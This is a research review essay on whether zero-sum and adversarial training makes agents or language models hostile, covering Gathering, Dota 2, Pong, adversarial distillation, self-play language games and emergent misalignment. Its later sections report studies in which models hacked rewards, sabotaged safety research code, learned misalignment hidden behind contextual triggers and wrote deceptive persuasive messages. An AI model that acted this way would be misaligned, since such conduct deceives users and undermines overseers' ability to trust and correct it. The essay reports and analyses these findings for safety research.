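*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives its collector a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent from the game. The removal itself changes neither agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

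Each agent learned from its own rewards and treated the other as part of its environment. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. After 40 million training steps, they measured aggression as the number of times agents fired, including misses, divided by the time both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when later learning changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it. Leibo and colleagues plot this trend but don't give the rates.

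A simplified version shows why scarcity matters. Suppose an agent can pick at most two apples in five steps, and aiming at and hitting the rival takes five steps and removes it for the next 25. Two apples grow every five steps when apples are scarce, and there are more than the two agents can pick when they are plentiful. The table shows how many apples each agent collects in 30 steps.

| | Both only pick apples | One agent attacks first |
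|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 6 each | Attacker 10, rival 2 |
| Plentiful | 12 each | Attacker 10, rival 2 |

In Gathering, attacking a rival earns an agent 4 extra apples when apples are scarce but leaves it with 2 fewer when they are plentiful, because the attacker loses time and could not have picked the rival's apples anyway. The reward rule is the same in both cases, but when apples are scarce the agents collect 12 between them whatever happens, so they are in effect playing a constant-sum game. Someone who worries about zero-sum training could therefore argue that Gathering isn't a clear example of harm without a zero-sum objective. The objective in the code still has no minus sign, so a developer who checked only the code would miss the conflict.

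*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a larger version of Gathering for policies written by language models. It also notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

The agents' properties also mattered. Those that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, since an attack takes time now and brings its reward only later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues explain by saying that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one catches the prey, so the harder skill is coordination, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Greater capacity seems to have helped agents learn whatever skill the game rewarded, rather than making them aggressive in general.

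*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a related game in which agents share a stock of apples that they can deplete. Early in training, apples were plentiful, so the agents gained nothing from attacking each other with the beam and soon stopped. They started again once they had become good enough at harvesting to make apples scarce. This is more consistent with attacking as a learned way to get apples than with a lasting wish to hurt others.

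Attacks can sometimes protect a shared resource. When only one of twelve agents could fire the beam, it took over a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than the others. When the researchers disabled the beam for everyone, the agents learned much less sustainable habits. A count of attacks therefore doesn't measure how much harm a group suffers overall.

### A zero-sum reward in a game about fighting

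OpenAI Five had both a zero-sum reward and plenty of chances to attack. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it for ten months on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base and can kill enemy characters, who return later (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The system played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

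A game lasts about 45 minutes, so wins provide feedback only rarely, and Berner and colleagues also rewarded intermediate results. A hero earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each point of experience, and lost 1 for dying. It also lost 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, only because a kill already brings so much gold and experience, not to discourage harm. The researchers then subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, which made the game's rewards zero-sum.

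Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience. Ignoring changes in health, the killer's own reward is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6.

| | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | 0.2 |
| Victim | −1 | −1.32 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.32 |

The rewards of all ten heroes now add up to zero. The subtraction gives each hero on the killer's team 0.2 for the enemy's death alone, and would do so even if no one on the team had gained any gold or experience.

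Unlike a GAN's generator, OpenAI Five's network also received the information needed to track those losses. Its roughly 16,000 input values at each step included the health of visible units and the number of times each hero had died.

OpenAI Five fought a lot. In the first game against OG, it killed three human-controlled heroes in a row after about 18 minutes, then gathered its heroes to advance and predicted a 95 percent chance of winning. At another point, its heroes were attacking a tower when a few defenders arrived, and most of them chased the defenders a fair distance instead of finishing the tower. A player might do this out of spite, to earn the gold for a kill, or to get the defenders out of the way.

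The fighting didn't depend on the detailed rewards. In a smaller experiment, the researchers rewarded only winning or losing, so kills earned nothing directly. The system learned more slowly but still learned to coordinate fights toward the end of a game. Both versions used a zero-sum reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the minus sign, but it suggests that agents learn to attack in Dota 2 because attacking helps them win.

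After the match, people could also play on the same team as the system. OpenAI quotes one of them, Sheever, who said that a hero controlled by the system had given its life for her. Human teammates were new to the system, which had trained with copies of itself, and this anecdote gives no sign that its aggression extended to them. But training had also taught the system to help teammates. Later in training, heroes shared more of their team's rewards, so losing one hero could be worthwhile if the rest of the team gained enough. This episode is therefore weak evidence about the system's attitude toward others.

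### Changing only the reward

An experiment with the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, comes closer to isolating the sign. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) always gave a player −1 for missing the ball. They varied the reward for scoring from 1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalized both players whenever either missed. The game, the possible moves and the learning method stayed the same.

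| Reward for scoring | Sum of both rewards | Average hits per point | Average frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.15 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.93 | 148 |
| 0 | −1 | 4.31 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.20 | 433 |
| −1 | −2 | 654.66 | 393 |

With a reward of −1 for scoring, the agents sometimes moved to the edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across for a very long time. The average number of hits for that version is imprecise, with a spread of 543 over ten games. Agents that couldn't gain by scoring also stopped serving, since they could only lose points by playing. The game then restarted only when one of their occasional random moves served the ball.

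How the agents played therefore depended much more on the sign of the reward for the opponent's miss than on whether the game was exactly zero-sum. Lowering that reward from 1 to 0.5 meant the game was no longer zero-sum, but the number of hits per point hardly changed. The long rallies appeared only when the reward was −0.75 or lower. Tampuu and colleagues didn't test the trained agents in another game, so their results don't show whether the behavior seen in training reflects a lasting disposition.

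### Comparing the cases

The next table puts these cases beside the three methods from earlier sections. The GAN is the version with the original loss.

| Case | Zero-sum? | What the number measures | Harming action? | Can anyone be harmed? | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes | How well the discriminator tells real from fake | No | No | Realistic pictures |
| Adversarial training | Yes | The classifier's loss | No | Not in training | More robust classifiers |
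| Nash preference learning | Yes | How often a judge prefers an answer | None against the rival | Readers, if an answer misleads them | Answers that judges prefer |
| Reversed text reward | No opponent | Human disapproval | Yes, writing offensive text | Readers | Only explicit text |
| Reversed toxicity score | No opponent | Predicted toxicity | Only through a person who makes the substance | Yes, if someone makes it | Toxic designs |
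| Gathering | No | An agent's own apples | Yes, the beam | Only in the sense of losing apples | More attacks when apples were scarce |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | A team's success minus the enemy's | Yes, attacking heroes | Human opponents can lose a game they chose to play | Frequent attacks on enemies |
| Pong, ordinary | Yes | Points won minus points lost | Yes, scoring | Only in the sense of losing points | Short rallies |
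| Pong, both penalized | No | Points lost by either player | Yes, scoring | Only in the sense of losing points | Very long rallies |

The GAN alone is enough to show that a zero-sum objective can exist without harmful behavior. The reversed text reward likewise shows that harmful behavior can occur in training without an opponent. In Gathering, agents can learn to attack each other even though neither's reward depends on the other's, but scarcity puts their interests in conflict.

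Causes are harder to establish. In the five cases where a system learned to attack, offend, poison or beat a rival, doing so raised its reward, either directly or through something like extra apples. The reward plausibly explains the behavior, but we would expect any successful training to show the same pattern. The cases, which include a picture generator, a chemistry program and a team of simulated fighters, also differ in many other ways, including their networks, data and learning methods. And the three methods from earlier sections may have been harmless simply because they had no action that could harm an opponent.

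We also can't use the table to estimate how often a reversed sign leads to harm. Researchers described the reversed text reward and the reversed toxicity score because the results were alarming. A sign error that produces gibberish, which Ziegler and colleagues say is the most common result, usually gets fixed without anyone writing about it.

Comparisons within a single study give stronger evidence. In the Gathering study, the researchers changed the supply of apples but kept the reward the same, so scarcity caused the extra attacks. In the Pong study, the researchers changed the reward but kept the game the same, so the reward caused the difference in play. Combining the two designs would test the effect of the minus sign where agents can harm each other, by rewarding agents in Gathering either for their own apples, as before, or for their own apples minus the rival's.

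In the simplified example, an attack gives the attacker 10 apples and the rival 2, a difference of 8, while peaceful picking gives a difference of 0. With the zero-sum reward, attacking is worth 8 whether apples are scarce or plentiful. With the original reward, it is worth 4 when apples are scarce and −2 when they are plentiful. The two rewards should lead to clearly different behavior when apples are plentiful. To look for a lasting disposition, researchers would still need to test agents trained with each reward after training, in a situation where attacking brings no advantage.

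## Does the comparison hold for language models trained against an opponent?

A GAN's generator starts with random weights and learns everything it knows about pictures through one discriminator. Before developers train a language model against an opponent, they have already trained it to predict a huge amount of human writing, including war propaganda, divorce quarrels and Iago's speeches in *Othello*. Predicting a villain's next line is easier for a model that represents what the villain wants and what would hurt his victim. A language model can therefore probably represent other people's preferences, which a generator can't, and it can write in the voice of someone who wishes others ill.

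Training would have to create a spiteful preference from scratch in a generator, but in a language model it might only have to make an existing spiteful persona appear more often. Macé and colleagues list imitation as one of the routes to spite, and an objective that rewards beating a rival might strengthen spite that a model has learned by imitation. Several recent methods train language models against opponents, so researchers could now look for this effect.

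### Passing for the teacher

The closest relative of a GAN among these methods is generative adversarial distillation. Distillation trains a small student model on the answers of a larger teacher. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, turned it into a game for cases where developers can see the teacher's text but not its internal probabilities. The student answers a prompt, and a discriminator gives one score to the student's answer and another to the teacher's. The two models contest the function

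V = average of −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where D is the score and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The discriminator lowers V by scoring the teacher higher, and the student raises V by closing the gap. If the teacher's answer leads by 2 points, V is 0.127, and if the scores are equal, it is 0.693.

This game is zero-sum as formulated, but in training the student's reward is the score of its own answer, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero. The same is true of GANs trained with the non-saturating loss.

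The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the five students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Each student first trained for one pass through the data by imitating the teacher directly, while the discriminator trained on the same data. The student and discriminator then played the game for two passes. GPT-4o scored the answers to 500 chat prompts. The largest student's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 for plain imitation and 51.7 for the teacher. These differences are small, and Ye and colleagues chose which saved copy of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score. But human judges also preferred the game-trained students, which won more than half of their comparisons and lost fewer than 30 percent in almost every case.

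In one of their experiments, an opponent that kept learning made the student less prone to misconduct. When they froze the discriminator before training the student, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. Continuing to train the discriminator prevented this for thousands of steps.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a similar game to teach reasoning from examples of expert answers. One language model plays both sides. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead.

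The table gives accuracy on two kinds of math problem and the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to an expert's poem. The last column is for ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, and no such program exists for poems.

| Task and model size | Best rival method without a checker | Adversarial game | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
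| General mathematics, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

In Cai and colleagues' work, the policy learned to try combinations of numbers and backtrack when a result was too high. They say that it earns its reward by "deceiving the critic", which sounds sinister, but the most reliable way to make the critic mistake its answers for an expert's was to answer as an expert would.

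A policy might also pass by copying an expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a critic trained only to tell expert text from policy text tends to learn style instead of the quality of the reasoning. To address this, the paper counts the policy's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. This is a real flaw, but it involves shallow imitation rather than malice.

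The tie option also shows that performance depends little on the game being exactly zero-sum. The payoffs add to 1 except after a tie, when they add to the sum of the two tie rewards. In one set of runs, Cai and colleagues set the policy's tie reward to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the critic's tie reward stayed at 0.55, one of the values they tested, the payoffs after a tie added to 0.75, 0.95 and 1.15. Accuracy on validation problems was 40.8, 40.2 and 42.0 percent, respectively, with no clear pattern.

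The main evaluations in both papers measure answer quality and don't test for hostility. Cai and colleagues write that their method's risks match those of more capable language models in general and that none needs special mention. As in Nash-style preference learning, a player can only write its own answer and can't damage its rival's, so it would be surprising for hostility to appear in these games. Work on them continues with *SODA* (2026), which offers an alternative to the distillation game, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which keeps the adversarial approach.

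### Games played in words

In other methods, the model talks to its opponent and can make it lose. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game Adversarial Taboo in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, but loses if the guess is wrong. The attacker's total reward is the negative of the defender's.

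One model plays both roles. It first imitates games that GPT-4 played against itself, then trains on three rounds of self-play, learning only from the winners' moves. The minus sign in the zero-sum objective determines which player's moves the model copies. LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight benchmarks, most of them reasoning tests, rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. Baichuan-2-13B's average rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then to 56.8.

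Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on two guessing games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. After self-play, the model scored 47.8 and 48.8, slightly below where it started. They attribute the difference from Taboo to its adversarial setup, but the games differ in much more than their payoffs. Guess My City, as they note, covers a narrow range of topics, while their version of Taboo drew on a list of 50,000 common words.

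An attacker wins at Taboo by misdirection, so this training rewards a mild form of deceit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the harmful effects enough and that it is unclear whether their models learned to cheat or bluff. They urge developers to run safety checks on models trained this way.

*SPIRAL* trains models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. The gains are larger than for Taboo. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on average over eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, though the games contained no benchmark problems. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games instead raised its average only to 39.7 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points.

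*SPIRAL* trains one model on both players' payoffs in zero-sum self-play, which makes the updates noisy. To correct for this, it subtracts a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game. Without this correction, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40 percent.

To explain the gains, *SPIRAL* used another language model to look for particular reasoning habits in 290 games and 46,792 math solutions. Late in training, the game-playing model broke problems into cases in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of math solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of math solutions, perhaps because fewer math problems call for it.

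So habits from zero-sum games carry over to tasks with no opponent. This makes the worry about spite more plausible than it was for image generators, since a hostile habit could spread in the same way. *SPIRAL* also comes closer to the conditions Macé and colleagues described, because it trains on several games at once and its learner can represent a rival. But its main experiments test only reasoning and skill in games, and it leaves cooperative games to future work. By the likelihood-ratio argument, better mathematics is evidence about spite only if spiteful and ordinary models would perform differently at mathematics.

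*GameSmith* (October 2026) synthesizes games to scale up zero-sum self-play, so the number of games available for training may soon grow. If a variety of games favors a general motive over memorized moves, models trained this way would be the ones to test for such a motive.

### How misconduct spreads

Even if nobody has tested these models for hostility, other experiments show that a language model can learn bad behavior from one narrow task and show it in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the study behind the sloppy-code case that Quanta Magazine described, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked eight open questions unrelated to code. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model gave none.

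They trained a second model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other ways. When given code for safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

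In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked its reward almost all the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

A simple calculation shows why the prompt could matter so much. Suppose that a malicious persona produces 2 percent of a model's answers, a helpful persona produces the rest, and training updates these shares by Bayes' rule. If each example of secretly insecure code is three times as likely to come from the malicious persona, five examples multiply its odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises its share to 83 percent. If the user has asked for insecure code, the helpful persona is equally likely to supply it, so the malicious persona's share stays at 2 percent.

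These results are a serious problem for any explanation based only on the sign of the objective. In the study by Betley and colleagues, both models learned the same code with the same loss, and only the request differed. In Anthropic's study, the training tasks rewarded the same cheating in both versions. Neither study had an opponent or changed the sign of any payoff. If the sign of the objective determined how the model learned to behave elsewhere, the two versions in each study should have generalized alike, but they didn't.

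The same may be true of zero-sum games. Prompts in *SPIRAL* and in the Taboo experiments tell the model which game it is playing and in which role. Kind people also try to win at tic-tac-toe, so rewarding wins should do little to strengthen a malicious persona. If the prompt instead described each win as ruining an unwilling stranger, the same moves and rewards might teach the model something much worse. This is a guess based on studies of other tasks. Even if it is right, the contribution thesis could still be true, because the sign could have an effect when the framing is held fixed.

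However, personas may be the wrong explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The trained model gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another, and conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

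If Li and colleagues are right, the calculation above describes the wrong mechanism, and misconduct spreads more to similar questions than to questions in general. Their account may still fit the framing results, since changing the request also changes where the training examples lie in the model's representation. For zero-sum training, their account suggests testing for hostility in situations that resemble the games, such as bargaining or debate, before testing in ordinary conversation.

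Another objection is that a changed prompt may hide misconduct without preventing it. If every training prompt says that cheating is acceptable, the model can learn to cheat, and to do worse things, only when it sees such a line. A test without the line would then miss the misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states in its subtitle that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". A model that learned hostility in games could likewise seem friendly until something in its input resembled a game, so a fair test would have to include such inputs.

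The designs of both original studies are also open to criticism. Betley and colleagues selected their eight questions, so the 20 percent figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. Anthropic gave its model text about the tricks before the tasks, which made cheating easier to learn. Neither choice explains the effect of framing, because the researchers compared versions that shared these features.

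### When the audience pays

The harm may also fall on someone other than the opponent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences when selling products, campaigning for office and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each read both and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

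Each vote for one message is one the other doesn't get, so the contest for votes is constant-sum. The rival message comes from the same model, and the worst that happens to it is deletion. A false claim could mislead the audience, whose welfare is not part of either message's payoff.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check 1,024 messages per setting for misconduct and had people validate its judgments. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after training with the second method.

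| Problem | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

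Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. A trained sales model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Only the disinformation rate for Llama's posts about the news fell, by more than a quarter.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40 percent, but that is about four more messages in a thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the tables show that the gain came from Llama with the first training method and the rise from Llama with the second. With the first method, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent.

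Simulated customers may also be persuaded by different things than real ones. El and Zou tested this with the sales messages, and people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The training therefore made the messages more appealing to people, though this test doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

The main experiments don't show whether competition itself caused the rise in misconduct, because they have no comparison group of models trained on messages that the audience rated one at a time. A model that earned a fixed commission for each sale would also gain from exaggerating. If its misconduct rose just as much, the cause would be the pressure to please an audience that can't check the facts, and competition would add nothing.

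The study does show that looking for hostility between players can miss the harm. A model can learn to tell customers that a case is silicone because the claim sells, without any ill will toward the rival message or the customers. Macé and colleagues worry about preferences for frustrating others, but this behavior is closer to indifference, which can hurt just as many people.

Competition can affect a model even without training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had groups of three language models play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and assessed their personas before and after. Models with default instructions took on antisocial traits after competitive play, and more so after playing against models with malicious instructions. None of these games is zero-sum, and all allow players to gain by cooperating. Since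 the models weren't trained on the games, the change must have come from what they read and wrote during play. A researcher who tests a model right after a game could mistake this temporary effect for a disposition that training instilled.

### One negotiation with three objectives

To learn what the sign contributes, researchers would have to change it and leave the rest alone. The closest attempt with language models is by Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two players divide some books, hats and balls, and each knows only how much the items are worth to itself. They exchange messages and then submit proposals in private. If the proposals don't fit together, both get nothing. If they do, and the items are worth X to player 1 and Y to player 2, player 1's reward is

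X + λY

and player 2's is Y + λX. The researchers used three values of λ. The table shows a division worth 7 to player 1 and 4 to player 2.

| λ | Kind of game | Rewards after this deal | Rewards without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperative | 11, 11 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | Partly competitive | 7, 4 | 0, 0 |
| −1 | Zero-sum | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

In the zero-sum version, player 2 should refuse this deal, and the player who would lose from any other uneven deal should refuse it too, so rational players have nothing to negotiate about.

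In each of up to ten rounds, Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, then trained it on the dialogues with above-average rewards. Average rewards rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the partly competitive one. The models also did better with human partners, mainly because they reached agreement far more often.

The models also became more honest, or at least more accurate. GPT-4 checked each message for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and broken agreements. The share of messages with these faults fell from 27 to 6 percent in the partly competitive game and from 24 to 4 percent in the cooperative one. An earlier study of the same game found that self-play increased lying. The new result suggests that training with some conflict of interest doesn't by itself make a model deceptive. However, the count includes honest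 mistakes as well as lies, and much of the improvement may come from fewer mistakes.

Training on the zero-sum version mostly failed. The models learned to agree with copies of themselves but routinely failed to reach agreements with people, and they did not improve against GPT-4. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, and refusing a losing deal is correct play, so the failed agreements aren't evidence of hostility.

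The three versions also differed in more than λ. Few zero-sum games ended with a positive reward, so the researchers also kept dialogues that ended in an agreement worth zero, which changed the training procedure. The models also received task instructions. If those instructions state the objective, their wording changes along with the sign of λ, and the framing studies show that wording alone can have a large effect.

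No published experiment seems to have varied whether a language model's training is zero-sum, kept the task and wording fixed, and then tested the model for hostility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished work on constant-sum games may include such an experiment.

The negotiation game would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = −1, using the same instructions and the same rule for keeping dialogues, and then have both play the version with λ = 0. Each model would receive a final offer worth 2 to itself and 9 to its partner. Refusing would leave both with nothing. If the model trained with λ = −1 refused more often, training with a negative λ would have changed its behavior even in a game where refusing lowers its own reward. The model might still be acting from habit. To check, the researchers could state the new rewards in the prompt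 and see whether it kept refusing.
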